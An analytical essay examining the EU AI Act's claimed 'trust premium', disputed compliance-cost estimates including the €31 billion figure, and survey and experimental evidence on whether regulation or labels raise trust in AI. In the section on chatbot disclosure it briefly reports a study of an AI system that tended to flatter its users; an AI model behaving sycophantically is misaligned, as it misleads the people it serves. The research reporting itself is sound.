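# The trust premium claimed in the EU AI Act impact assessment

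## What the Commission claimed in 2021

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed it on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament's Policy Department for Transformation, Innovation and Health says the Act was adopted in June 2024 and calls it the first comprehensive regulatory framework for AI.

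The Commission published an economic argument for the proposal alongside it. It argued that regulation would make people trust AI more, that this trust would increase demand for AI, and that the extra demand would make up for what firms had to spend on compliance. "Trust premium" is a label for that extra demand. The Commission wrote about trust, demand and uptake (the share of firms or people who use AI, or the amount they buy), but did not use the term in the chapters that set out the argument.

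The Act sorts AI by risk. It bans a few practices, including certain kinds of manipulation and social scoring. Its main requirements apply to high-risk systems, which are either used for a purpose the Act lists, such as recruitment, or serve as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Providers of these systems must meet requirements on training data, documentation, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Before selling a system, they must also put it through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the requirements. Under the 2021 plan, most providers in the listed uses would run this check themselves, while outside bodies would check safety components and remote biometric identification in public places. For chatbots and deepfakes, the only duty would be to tell people that AI is involved. There would be no new duties for other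 AI.

### The five options

In an impact assessment, Commission staff explain why the EU should act and compare what different policies would achieve and cost. The one for the AI Act is the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), staff working document SWD(2021) 84. The staff compared five options with a baseline of no new EU law and described each option's expected effect on trust.

| Option | Content | Expected effect on users' trust |
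|---|---|---|
| 1 | A voluntary EU label | Uncertain, because nobody knew how many firms would apply |
| 2 | Separate rules for particular sectors or uses | A gain for those uses only, possibly a late one |
| 3 | Binding rules for high-risk systems | A gain where trust matters most |
| 3+ | Option 3, plus voluntary codes of conduct for other AI | As option 3, plus whatever firms build through the codes |
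| 4 | Binding rules for all AI | As option 3, plus marginal gains elsewhere |

The Commission preferred option 3+, which combined binding rules for high-risk AI with voluntary codes of conduct for other AI, over option 4, which applied binding rules to all AI. Its case against option 4 limits the trust argument. It argued that much AI, such as industrial AI, does not depend on public trust, so binding rules for those systems would add costs and bring little or no extra demand.

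### Trust and legal certainty

The European Commission began by arguing that citizens would not want to accept AI if they saw it repeatedly endanger people or infringe their rights. Businesses with reluctant customers would then find it harder to invest in AI, and demand would stay below its potential. The Commission cited opinion surveys to support this.

The Commission described the remedy in about a page, in section 6.1.2, and gave two ways in which regulation can raise uptake. Regulation would increase users' trust, which would bring "a corresponding increase in the demand by AI using companies". It would also increase legal certainty, which would make it easier for suppliers to develop products that people want to buy.

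The trust channel has more steps than that sentence suggests. The mistrust that worried the Commission was mostly among citizens and customers, but the demand comes from companies. For example, if a bank is considering an AI system for loan decisions, the channel works only if the bank's customers know or sense that the law protects them, become more willing to accept such decisions as a result, and thereby make the bank more willing to buy the system.

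The Commission gave two reasons for the first of these steps. It said that users trust legal requirements they can enforce in court more than voluntary commitments, and that an early law would keep AI from acquiring a bad reputation. Both reasons are plausible, but the section gives no evidence for either. Its two footnotes both cite the consultancy McKinsey, on how far EU companies lag behind American ones in using AI and on how much fast adopters stand to gain. The word "corresponding" is the only indication of how much demand a given rise in trust would bring.

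Legal certainty, by contrast, affects suppliers and investors whether or not customers feel any differently about AI. A supplier learns whether its system counts as high-risk and, if so, what it must do and how to prove that it has complied. If the system is not on the high-risk list, the supplier learns that it can carry on as before. Investors can price the risk.

The Commission also applied its legal certainty argument to the demand side. It wrote that businesses and public authorities may hold back from using AI because they fear being held responsible for infringing someone's fundamental rights, and that clear rules would relieve both providers and users of such worries. The bank might buy its system because customers have come to trust AI or because its own lawyers have stopped objecting, and the sales figures would be the same either way. A rise in uptake after the law is therefore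 not, on its own, evidence of a trust premium.

### Does the gain cover the cost?

The European Commission answered this question more firmly in some parts of the impact assessment than in others. In section 6.1.5, on competitiveness and innovation, it described two opposing effects. Compliance costs make AI projects more expensive and less attractive, while higher uptake makes them more attractive. The Commission concluded that "the overall impact will depend on the balance of these two factors".

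The Commission then described outcomes that are hard to reconcile with a full offset. Providers might shift investment towards AI outside the scope of the rules, because the costs would make that AI relatively more attractive. They would have little reason to do so if the gains from trust reliably covered those costs. The Commission also imagined recruitment software that is profitable without safeguards but loses money once the provider has to stop it from discriminating against women. It wrote that the fundamental right prevails over the lost business in such a case. That is a respectable defence of the law, but it does not depend on a trust premium. The Commission regarded the danger as theoretical and thought it very unlikely that such limited costs would keep the technology out of a fifth of the world market.

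Section 7.3, on efficiency, has no such condition. There the Commission wrote that the costs of option 3 "are compensated by a strong positive impact" on the applications that need it most. Although the sentence does not mention trust, that is the natural reading of "impact", because the Commission had earlier described high-risk cases as the ones where trust is most needed, and it went on to reject option 4 because increased trust would compensate for only a little of the cost. But the "impact" could also include safer products and better protection of rights. In that case, the Commission was judging that the law's benefits to society justify its costs, not forecasting that firms will recover their costs.

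The Commission had a simpler argument for the voluntary label. A firm would join only if it expected the benefits to exceed the costs, so the scheme could not impose a net cost on firms. That argument does not apply to binding rules, because firms must comply whether or not they benefit. A sceptic might add that if customers rewarded trustworthy AI, firms would seek the label without being forced to. The Commission would presumably reply that customers believe an enforceable law more readily than a company's promise, so a firm cannot create the same trust by itself. The offset then depends on how much more trust a law creates than a label, which the Commission did not estimate.

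The assessment is also inconsistent about where the extra demand would appear. The section on competitiveness confines the increase in uptake under option 3 to a small group of high-risk applications. In the section on environmental effects, the Commission expected the increase in trust to spread to low-risk AI as well, because developers reuse components and ideas. If only high-risk systems benefit, the extra demand for them has to cover their compliance costs. If the benefit spreads, a modest cost for high-risk systems could bring gains across the whole market, but much of the gain would go to firms that had paid nothing.

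### Why small firms were supposed to gain most

The wide version also underlies what the European Commission said about small and medium-sized enterprises. A large platform or a well-known online shop already has customers who trust it, for reasons that have little to do with AI. A small company that nobody has heard of does not, so it benefits more from a higher general level of trust in AI. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) makes the same point when it says that large companies can also rely on their brand image.

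The Commission also claimed two advantages unrelated to trust. The regulation would reduce legal uncertainty and the need to adapt to different rules in each member state, both of which hurt firms without a legal department more.

The Commission also acknowledged that small firms are at a disadvantage. Large companies can spread the work of learning the rules over more products, and fixed costs over more customers, and they have more money to absorb both. Free advice and testing facilities would help small firms, but the Commission admitted that this support would not fully offset their costs. It left open whether some of them would stay out of certain high-risk markets, although a page earlier it had stated that the requirements would not create a barrier to entry. The argument shows why a small firm would gain more than a large one from a given rise in trust, but not that the gain would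 exceed the costs for a small provider of high-risk systems.

### What the Regulatory Scrutiny Board found

Before publication, the draft went to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal panel that checks the quality of impact assessments. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) contains two verdicts. The Board met on 16 December 2020 and gave a negative opinion. It found the link to the planned liability rules unclear and the content of the options too thin. It also could not tell how large the costs were for the kinds of AI the law would regulate, or whether those costs might shut out small firms. It asked the staff, among other things, to look at other countries' experience with trust and uptake and to explain what success would look like.

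In March 2021 the Board gave a revised draft a positive opinion, with a reservation about the costs. It wrote that the staff had still not clearly justified the cost levels or given sources for them, and asked the staff to explain where and why their figures differed from the supporting study.

The Board attached a table of expected benefits, taken from the draft. For both "Higher trust and legal certainty in AI" and higher uptake, the table gives "Not directly quantifiable" instead of a euro figure. According to a note, the staff could in theory have calculated such effects with much more data or a large number of assumptions. They used a different label, "Not quantifiable", for effects they considered impossible to calculate, such as the value of avoiding infringements of fundamental rights. The table also puts trust and legal certainty in a single row, which would have made it hard to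 put a separate figure on either.

Like the draft, the published sections on economic impacts and efficiency give no euro value for the trust effect, although the Board had warned that the final version might differ. The assessment gives many figures for costs, including a total of €100 million to €500 million for compliance by 2025, but the trust benefit that was supposed to compensate for them is only an expectation.

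### The large sums nearby

In the chapter on mistrust, the European Commission quoted two estimates of large economic benefits. McKinsey estimated that AI could add some €2.7 trillion, or 20%, to Europe's combined economic output by 2030. The European Parliament's research service found that a common EU framework on the ethics of AI could bring €294.9 billion in additional GDP and 4.6 million jobs by the same year.

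McKinsey estimated what AI itself might contribute if Europe develops and spreads it in line with its current assets and digital position. The figure indicates how much is at stake if mistrust slows adoption, but it does not measure how large that slowdown is or how much of it a law would remove.

The Parliament's figure is more relevant because it concerns regulation. But according to a footnote in the impact assessment, it compares one common framework with fragmented national action. It therefore measures the benefit of having one set of rules instead of many, which could exist even if no one's trust in AI changed. One also can't simply subtract the compliance costs from it, because the Commission calculated those costs against a baseline without national AI laws.

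### Whose claim it was

The cost figures came from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) wrote under contract to the Commission. It is commonly known as the CEPS study, after the think tank that carried it out with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. Its economic chapter covers direct regulatory costs. The chapter's conclusion gives the cost of compliance, of conformity assessment and of setting up a quality management system (a firm's documented procedures for keeping its products up to standard), with the caveat that the estimates depend on how the market develops and how the law defines high risk. It does not mention trust or claim that extra demand would repay the costs.

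The Commission's contractors, Renda and colleagues, were in one respect more pessimistic than the Commission about small firms. They warned that the one-off cost of a quality management system could act as an entry barrier and dampen competition in lightly regulated industries, though they expected only a moderate effect on the survival of small firms if the rules covered only high-risk systems. The Commission, not its contractors, argued that trust would offset the costs.

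The European Commission promised to collect data relevant to the claimed trust premium. It undertook to publish a review five years after the law became applicable, and it drew up a provisional list of indicators to follow in the meantime. The Commission planned to measure two of them every year, the level of trust in artificial intelligence and the share of companies using AI, which correspond to the two ends of the trust channel.

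## What compliance was estimated to cost, and the €31 billion dispute

The more the law costs, the larger the trust premium would have to be to offset it, and the published cost estimates are far apart. For 2025, the Commission expected compliance to cost firms between €100 million and €500 million, while a think tank that opposed the proposal expected €10.9 billion. Both estimates started from the model in the CEPS study.

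### The CEPS model

Renda and colleagues assumed an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. They based this figure on online price lists for custom-built AI and wrote that the exact figure mattered little. They wanted to express compliance cost as a percentage of development cost so that they could apply that percentage to all AI spending in the EU.

The compliance estimate used the Standard Cost Model, which governments use to estimate the burden of regulation. The analyst lists the tasks a rule creates, estimates the minutes each takes and multiplies that time by an hourly wage. Here the wage was €32, the EU average in information and communication. The tasks came to about 343 hours a year, or €10,977. Security testing, extra data and software, and a fifth of a full-time employee added €18,300. The total was €29,277 a year, or 17.2% of the value of the system.

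Some firms would do part of this work without a law, so Renda and colleagues subtracted a business-as-usual discount. They assumed that sectors that handle a lot of data are better prepared. The discount was half of the cost for the IT industry, which ranked highest, and less than 6% for transport. The average was 9%. They then assumed that other sectors would move closer to the IT industry as they got used to the new rules, which raised the average discount to 36% by 2025. That left a cost of €18,629 per system, or 11% of the system's value.

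Most of the discount assumes that firms will learn to comply at lower cost, but they would do this learning because of the law. It is reasonable to expect costs to fall with experience, but the discount is supposed to remove only what firms would have spent anyway. On that stricter reading, the discount stays at 9% and the cost per system at about €26,600.

Finally, Renda and colleagues scaled the cost per system up to the whole EU market. Two market forecasts put EU spending on AI in 2025 at €31.7 billion and €66.3 billion, enough for roughly 186,000 or 390,000 average systems. Assuming that 10% of these would be high-risk, they estimated a total compliance cost of €347 million to €726 million for 2025. They estimated that having an outside body examine every high-risk system would add €23,000 per system, or €16,800 if the product already had to undergo a conformity assessment. Under the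 higher forecast, this doubled the total to €1.45 billion.

### How the Commission reached a lower figure

The European Commission took its figures from this model but counted only three of the five requirements as costs for providers.

| Requirement | Yearly cost per system in the CEPS study | Treatment in the impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | Cost for the provider |
| Documentation | €4,390 | Cost for the provider |
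| Information for users | €3,627 | Cost for the provider |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | Cost for the user, left out of the total |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | Normal business practice, left out of the total |

The first three add up to €10,780. The Commission rounded this to about €10,000 and deducted a third for business-as-usual costs, which left €6,000 to €7,000 per system. It treated that as 4–5% of the system's value. Applying this percentage to the higher market forecast gave a cost of about €3 billion if the rules covered all AI. The Commission expected 5–15% of systems to be high-risk, so it estimated the cost at €100 million to €500 million.

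There are reasons for both exclusions. A provider has to make sure that its product works even without the law, and the person who oversees a loan system works for the bank, not for the software company. But the bank still has to pay that person, which the Commission estimated would cost €5,000 to €8,000 a year. The Commission also wrote, in its section on competitiveness, that it makes no economic difference whether the developer or the user bears an obligation, since the user eventually pays either way. Leaving out this cost is awkward for the trust premium, because the premium is supposed to come from higher demand among the companies that use AI.

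The Commission also seems to have applied the business-as-usual discount twice. The 36% discount in the CEPS study covers all five requirements together and is worth €10,648 per system, almost exactly the cost of robustness and accuracy. If firms already do all the robustness and accuracy work, that accounts for the whole discount, and the other requirements should be counted at full cost. The Commission removed the cost of robustness and accuracy, then cut the rest by another third. Without the second deduction, the provider's cost would be about €10,800. The Commission did argue that firms take more care than average over high-risk systems, partly because some of the public is sceptical or hostile.

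The European Commission assumed that an outside body would need one to two and a half days to review a system's documents for conformity assessment, at a cost of €3,000 to €7,500. Few systems would need an outside check, so the total came to about €100 million. With these checks included, the official estimates for 2025 range from €200 million to €1.45 billion, depending on the document. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board had asked Commission staff to explain such differences.

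### Where the €31 billion came from

The much larger figure appeared in July 2021, when Benjamin Mueller wrote in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller was an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, which belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), described by the news site Tech Monitor as a pro-industry US think tank.

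Two months later the contractors published a rebuttal. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (CEPS, 2021) suggested that Mueller had probably multiplied their 17% by the higher forecast of all AI investment from 2021 to 2025. Adding up the yearly figures in the CEPS study supports this.

| Systems covered | Business-as-usual discount | Market forecast | Cost in 2025 | Cost in 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
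| All | No | High | €11.4 billion | €31.3 billion |
| All | Yes | High | €7.3 billion | €24.2 billion |
| 10% | Yes | High | €0.7 billion | €2.4 billion |
| 10% | Yes | Low | €0.3 billion | €1.0 billion |

The five-year total is too close to be a coincidence, although Mueller's figure of €10.9 billion for 2025 does not match exactly. Most of the gap between his figure and the official one comes from the number of systems covered. The discount removes less than a quarter of the five-year cost, while limiting the rules to high-risk systems removes nine-tenths of what remains. The total also includes €2.7 billion for 2021, when the law was only a proposal.

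CEPS objected to both choices, and a Commission official made the same objections to Tech Monitor. Mueller replied that the sectors on the high-risk list make up as much as 35% of the European economy, that the 10% was arbitrary and that regulators could extend the list later. He had a point about the 10%, which nobody had derived from a count of actual systems, but his 35% isn't a count of systems either. The proposal lists only particular uses within each sector. In education, for example, it covers systems that assess students or decide who gets in, but not every use of AI in a school. Even if 35% of systems were high-risk, the cost over the five years would be €11 billion with the high forecast and no discount, about a third of Mueller's headline figure.

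In December, *More Than Meets The AI* (Barczentewicz and Mueller, 2021) made another argument, that the proposal defined AI so broadly that it would regulate a wide range of ordinary software. This is a better objection to the official totals, because forecasts of AI spending may leave such software out. But ordinary software would face the main requirements only if it were used for a high-risk purpose.

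The fall in investment depends on the same assumption about coverage. Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, the press release for his report, attributed it to compliance costs deterring investment. If firms have a fixed budget for AI and every system becomes 17.2% more expensive, they can buy about 15% less AI. For the fall to reach almost 20%, they would have to cut the budget as well. If instead a tenth of systems become 11% more expensive, the same reasoning gives a fall of about 1%.

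Some critics focused on who had published the report. The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy* (2021) advised readers to look up a think tank's board members before taking its reports at face value. That's sensible advice, but the arithmetic alone shows where this report went wrong.

### The small firm and its quality management system

Mueller also wrote that a small firm would pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system. For a firm with a turnover of €10 million, he put this at about 40% of profits, which implies a 10% profit margin. The €400,000 is the CEPS estimate for a firm with no quality management system, which would pay up to €330,050 to set one up and take a first product through conformity assessment, plus €71,400 a year to maintain the quality management system.

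Renda and colleagues added the two figures together in the CEPS study and printed the total, €401,450, although CEPS complained that its original numbers were different and that Mueller had probably added them. The estimate doesn't fit Mueller's example because it is for a larger firm. It came from an expert on health software at Philips, who had described a company with 100 employees, while Mueller's small business had up to 50. For a firm of 50, the CEPS study estimates a first-year cost of €216,000 to €319,000. The upper end would take 32% of the profits in Mueller's example, and the €71,400 in later years would take about 7%.

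The Commission's official told Tech Monitor that a firm building such a system from scratch would be a "truly exceptional case". The official said most of the firms concerned already had one because of product safety law and would have no additional costs. This understates the cost. Renda and colleagues estimated that a 50-person firm with an existing system would still spend €159,000 to €202,000 in the first year to upgrade it and bring one product to market. Their estimate may be somewhat high, since it includes €62,400 for oversight work that they say such a firm would pay for anyway.

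The official's answer also doesn't apply to every firm. A maker of medical devices will have a quality management system, but a start-up that sells recruitment software may not, and the proposal required one from every provider of high-risk systems. The start-up could carry out its own conformity assessment and avoid the outside fees, which make up as much as €114,000 of the €401,450, but it would still have to build the quality management system. Neither CEPS nor the Commission included that expense in its EU total.

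Mueller answered that if most firms already have these systems, the law protects those firms from new competitors, and he challenged the Commission to reimburse everyone else. The Commission pointed to its planned support measures for new firms. Mueller's criticism here is more convincing than his headline figure, because the Commission had expected small, unknown firms to gain the most from trust.

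### If firms already do most of the work

Mueller made another argument against the business-as-usual discount. If competition already forces firms to make their systems robust and accurate, he told Tech Monitor, "surely that undermines the need for the law in the first place". The Commission's spokesperson replied that fundamental rights and safety cannot depend on companies' good will.

Both can be right, because firms differ. A discount of a third could mean that every firm already does a third of the work, or that a third of firms do all of it and the rest do none. In the second case, the law costs careful firms almost nothing and forces careless ones to change. But existing good practice reduces the law's benefits as well as its costs, because a firm that already meets the requirements has little to pay and its customers get a system that is no safer than before. The Commission can't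 subtract existing good practice from the law's cost and then count the same practice as a benefit of the law.

A trust premium could still exist, because customers cannot see how carefully a provider has tested its system. An outside check would give them a reason to trust it even if the provider changes nothing. But the Commission kept verification costs down by requiring outside checks for only a few kinds of system. For other high-risk systems, customers would have to rely on the provider's own claims, backed by a public register and fines of up to €30 million or 6% of turnover. This gives them more assurance than a voluntary promise but less than an independent inspection would.

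### What the official figures leave out

Haataja and Bryson, in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* (2021), reviewed the impact assessment and the CEPS study together. They criticised Mueller for overlooking that these are separate sources, but also observed that the Commission had excluded some categories of cost that its contractors had counted. Both sources also omit other costs.

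The €32 wage is probably too low. Renda and colleagues held a workshop where most of the experts said it was too low for AI specialists. They kept it because the people who objected worked in richer economies and €32 was the EU average. Labour accounts for about four-fifths of the €29,277, so a wage of €48 would raise the cost to about €41,200, or 24% of the value of the system.

They also left out the cost of outside legal advice, because the need for it varies so much between firms. Many companies told them they would need it for every requirement. The fees they found ranged from €250 to €1,600 an hour, so twenty hours of advice would add between €5,000 and €32,000. Even €5,000 is close to the Commission's estimate of the entire compliance cost per system.

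Renda and colleagues called the €29,277 an annual cost, but calculated each year's total by multiplying it only by the number of systems developed that year. Part of the cost, such as the data officer's time, presumably continues for as long as a system is in use, and the totals leave that part out for systems developed in earlier years. Renda and colleagues also did not estimate the sales a firm loses while it waits for certification.

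The share of systems classed as high-risk affects the cost estimate more than any of these. The European Commission admitted that it could not estimate costs precisely before legislators settled the list of high-risk uses. Under the high forecast, with the discount, each additional 10% of systems classed as high-risk would add €726 million to the CEPS figure for 2025.

### Later estimates

The consultancy Intellera (2022) compared several ways of calculating costs for small and medium-sized firms. It got about €4 million by treating costs as a fixed proportion of the value of the AI market, but €301,200 by adding up software development and the actual compliance work. This more than tenfold difference is a reason for caution about the official totals too, since CEPS and the Commission also assumed that costs rise in proportion to AI spending.

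Since the Act became law, the certification company BSI has set a minimum of three days for reviewing a system's documentation, compared with the one to two and a half days the Commission had assumed. At the daily rate behind the Commission's figures, three days would cost €9,000. The longer review affects only systems that need an outside assessment, so it does not change the overall cost estimate much.

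The €31 billion figure was still appearing in 2026, in the headline of *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), an opinion article in *The Parliament Magazine*. The figure is only in the headline, and the article itself gives DIGITALEUROPE's estimate of €3.3 billion a year. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who heads DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, wrote the article during the negotiations over the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify EU digital law. She called for a delay and for lighter rules for makers of machines and medical devices. The five years that Mueller had written about were over by then, and industry was still asking to postpone the deadlines.

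Bonefeld-Dahl put the initial cost for a firm with 50 employees at €320,000 to €600,000, with up to €150,000 a year after that. The lower figure is the CEPS maximum for a firm without a quality management system, although she was writing about industries where most firms have one. For the upper figure, she cited a 2025 study by the German AI Association, with €300,000 for operations, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. She described the €300,000 as an annual cost, so it doesn't seem to belong in the initial sum. She also repeated the 20% fall in investment and the 40% of profits without naming a source for either.

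Her article describes a manufacturer whose production kept stopping at night because animals set off the safety barriers. The company developed an AI camera that could tell people from other objects, but abandoned the project after looking at what the AI Act would require. Neither CEPS nor the Commission tried to put a value on projects that never reach the market, and a single case from a trade association cannot show how common they are.

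## Whether regulation makes people trust AI more

The European Commission gave no direct evidence that a law raises trust, but economic theory offers a reason to expect it. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described markets, such as the one for used cars, in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one (a "lemon") will pay only for average quality, so the owners of good cars stop selling. Average quality then falls, and buyers offer even less.

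Recruitment software could have the same problem. Suppose half the systems are good and worth €200,000 to an employer, and half are bad and worth €50,000. An employer who can't tell them apart will pay at most €125,000. If a good system costs €150,000 to build, its provider won't sell it, and employers who would have paid enough for it go without. If a law keeps bad systems off the market, employers can pay up to €200,000, and the provider can spend up to €50,000 on compliance without making a loss. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a trust premium could exist and exceed the compliance cost.

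For this to work, buyers have to know about the law, believe that authorities enforce it and be able to see which products comply. They also have to respond by using more AI, which they may not do. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a small artificial market. Over ten rounds, participants did tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and could hand each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them low-quality. Participants who saw how accurate each system was were better at avoiding the low-quality ones than those who saw no information about quality, but they did not use AI more often. Another group got full information and could pick systems that were right 90% of the time, yet delegated only about 58% of their decisions.

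A ban on lemons differs from a score, and the closest parallel to it is the comparison between groups that had no information and faced different numbers of lemons. These groups used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common. If real buyers behave like this, removing bad systems would raise demand by less than the improvement in quality justifies.

Erlei and colleagues also reviewed evidence from other markets. Prominently displayed hygiene grades, for example, led restaurants to improve and customers to switch to the better ones. That is good for diners, but it is not evidence that they ate out more.

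### What people know and believe about the Act

Many people have not heard of the law. The Decoder's *72% of Germans have never heard of the EU AI Act* reports on a survey of 1,001 people that the polling firm Forsa conducted for the TÜV Association, which represents German inspection and certification companies. This matters less for companies, since an employer buying recruitment software probably has a lawyer who knows the Act. Citizens may not need to know its name either. Most people trust supermarket food without being able to name a food safety law, but that trust comes from years of safe food.

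People differ widely in whether they believe AI rules will be enforced. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) covers 25 countries, nine of them in the EU. In the median EU country, 54% of adults trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively. The share was around seven in ten in Germany and the Netherlands but around four in ten in Greece and Italy. The German result is hard to reconcile with Forsa's survey, in which 68% of Germans had little or no confidence in official efforts to limit the risks of AI. Pew asked about the EU alone, while Forsa asked about German and European policy together, so the wording may explain part of the difference.

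People who were more excited than concerned about AI were generally more likely to trust the EU to regulate it. In Greece, 62% of those who were mainly excited did so, compared with 30% of those who were mainly concerned. This is a problem for the Commission's argument, because the law was supposed to reassure people who were worried about AI, and they tended to trust the EU less.

Buyers can recognise a compliant high-risk system by its CE marking, which also appears on toys and phone chargers. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* explains that the marking, which can be physical or digital, indicates that the system conforms to the Act. But outside regulated products, most providers check their own systems, so the mark is often the provider's own claim of compliance, backed by the threat of a fine. A job applicant may never see the mark, because the employer bought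 the software. And since every high-risk system needs the mark, it can raise confidence in all of them but can't help an employer choose between two legal products.

### The surveys the Commission cited

The Commission's evidence of public mistrust included two surveys. One, by the European consumer organisation BEUC, covered nine EU countries in November and December 2019, with more than 1,000 respondents in each, according to BEUC's *Artificial intelligence what consumers say* (2020). About 56% had low trust in authorities to control AI effectively, and the share was highest in Belgium, at 70%. The IT company Tieto published the other survey, of 2,648 respondents, in 2019. The Commission reported that only 12% of those in Sweden and Finland trusted private companies to deal with the ethical dilemmas of AI, and that 77% wanted ethical guidelines and regulation to bind companies that develop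 it.

These answers show that respondents mistrust AI and want rules for it, but not that rules would remove the mistrust. People can support strict rules for something, such as casinos, and still choose not to use it.

The 56% may even be evidence against the Commission's claim. The Act relies on those authorities for supervision, so a consumer who doubts them has little reason to feel reassured. The Commission could answer that people doubted the authorities because the law was too weak. Global Government Forum's *Major survey highlights Europeans’ fears over AI* gives this some support, reporting that fewer than 20% of respondents to the same survey thought current laws regulated AI efficiently. A stronger law might then improve trust in both the authorities and AI, but the survey did not test that.

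The Center for Data Innovation, the think tank behind the €31 billion estimate, criticised BEUC for asking people to judge existing legislation when only 9% called themselves well informed about AI. It also objected that BEUC shared the full results only with its members. It noted that trust was low even though the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, was already in force. The first criticism is fair for the question about legislation but matters less for the question about trust, because badly informed people are also customers.

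A later survey comes closer to the evidence the Commission needed. For *Artificial Intelligence across Europe*, Scantamburlo, Cortés and colleagues questioned 4,006 people in eight EU countries. Respondents named laws by national authorities among the most important ways to increase trust, along with education and transparent communication by providers. So Europeans do expect laws to raise trust, but people are not always good at predicting their own reactions. The survey also asked about laws in general, so it offers little evidence of how much the AI Act would change trust.

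### Trust over time and between countries

The Commission promised in 2021 to measure trust in AI every year, but it is unclear whether it has published any results. Other surveys can't easily fill the gap. BEUC found in 2019 that 56% of respondents had low trust in authorities in general, and Pew found in 2025 that 54% trusted the EU. These figures are not good evidence that trust has risen, because the surveys asked about different institutions and covered partly different countries.

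AI also changed a great deal in those years. ChatGPT came out after the Commission proposed the Act and before legislators adopted it. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, a two-wave survey study from 2025, reports a fall in acceptance. Such a fall would make any effect of the law hard to see, because trust could decline even if the law had kept it from falling further.

The largest recent survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. According to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, 70% believed AI needs regulation, 46% were willing to trust AI systems, and 66% used AI regularly. At least a fifth of respondents therefore used AI regularly without being willing to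 trust it.

The United States has lighter federal rules on AI than the EU, and Americans have less confidence than Europeans that their country will regulate it well. In Pew's survey, 44% of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, ten points below the EU median. Stanford University's AI Index Report 2026 puts Americans' trust in their government to regulate AI at 31%, against an average of 54% across the countries surveyed, according to the news site dev.ua.

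The AI Act can't be credited with this difference, since Germany and Greece are both subject to it yet are about 30 points apart in Pew's survey. Much of the variation seems to reflect what people think of the EU in general. In Poland, 61% of those with a favourable view of the EU trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 17% of those with an unfavourable view. Trust may also lead to regulation, since voters who trust their institutions may be more willing to let them pass strict laws. All these figures measure trust in regulators, while the trust premium depends on trust in AI.

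### Experiments with labels

Experiments avoid these problems because researchers randomly assign what each person sees. The clearest evidence for a trust effect comes from *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026). In the first experiment, 128 people imagined applying for a job at a company where an AI system decided whom to interview. Half saw a certification label for trustworthy AI, with an explanation of what it meant. On a seven-point scale, the label raised trust in the system's competence by 0.95 points and willingness to use it by 1.10. The effects were about twice as large in a second experiment with 232 people, where a label listing the criteria for trustworthy AI raised trust more than a plain one.

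Those participants were volunteers from social media, aged 28 on average. The third experiment used a sample of 846 people chosen to represent the UK population. The label again raised trust by roughly 0.8 to 1 point, but it raised willingness to use the system by only about half to three quarters of a point. The effect was similar whether the AI judged applications or recommended music, although the Commission had expected trust to matter much more in high-risk cases.

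There are two reasons not to apply these results directly to the AI Act. Participants in the third experiment read that a specialised foundation had awarded the label after a panel of experts checked the system, whereas most buyers of high-risk AI will have only the provider's own assurance. Participants also read that the unlabelled systems had "not received a certification label". This probably made those systems look worse than if nobody had mentioned labels, and may account for part of the measured gain.

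de Almeida and colleagues in fact found that people who had seen a labelled system trusted unlabelled ones less and were less willing to use them. The Commission had hoped that trust in high-risk AI would spread to low-risk AI, which will mostly carry no mark. This result suggests that it could do the opposite.

The source of a label matters too. *In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered online experiment, found that trust seals generally did not affect trust in AI, except among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. The experiment did not randomly assign that trust, so these people may simply have been more trusting. Still, the finding fits the lemons argument, in which a certificate is only as credible as the certifier. If the same holds for the AI Act, it will reassure many more people in Germany than in Greece.

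The Act requires chatbots to tell users that they are AI, and evidence on how this notice affects trust is mixed. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people and an AI system that tended to flatter its users. A plain notice that the system was AI had no detectable effect on how people saw it. Notices that warned about the flattery or its effects lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. By contrast, *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) cites a study funded by Meta in which people trusted an application more when they knew it was AI.

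In all these experiments, the researchers varied labels or notices, not laws. Hearing that a law covers every recruitment system could affect trust much less than seeing that experts have approved a particular one.

### Trust and trustworthiness

More trust in AI is not always an improvement, because a job applicant who trusts a system that discriminates against her is worse off for trusting it. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) argues that people's trust should match how trustworthy a system is, and that both trust and mistrust can be misplaced.

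Words alone can produce misplaced trust. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The choice of word did not significantly change how they judged particular situations, but those who read "trustworthy" saw the AI as more benevolent, even though software in a car has no goodwill towards its driver.

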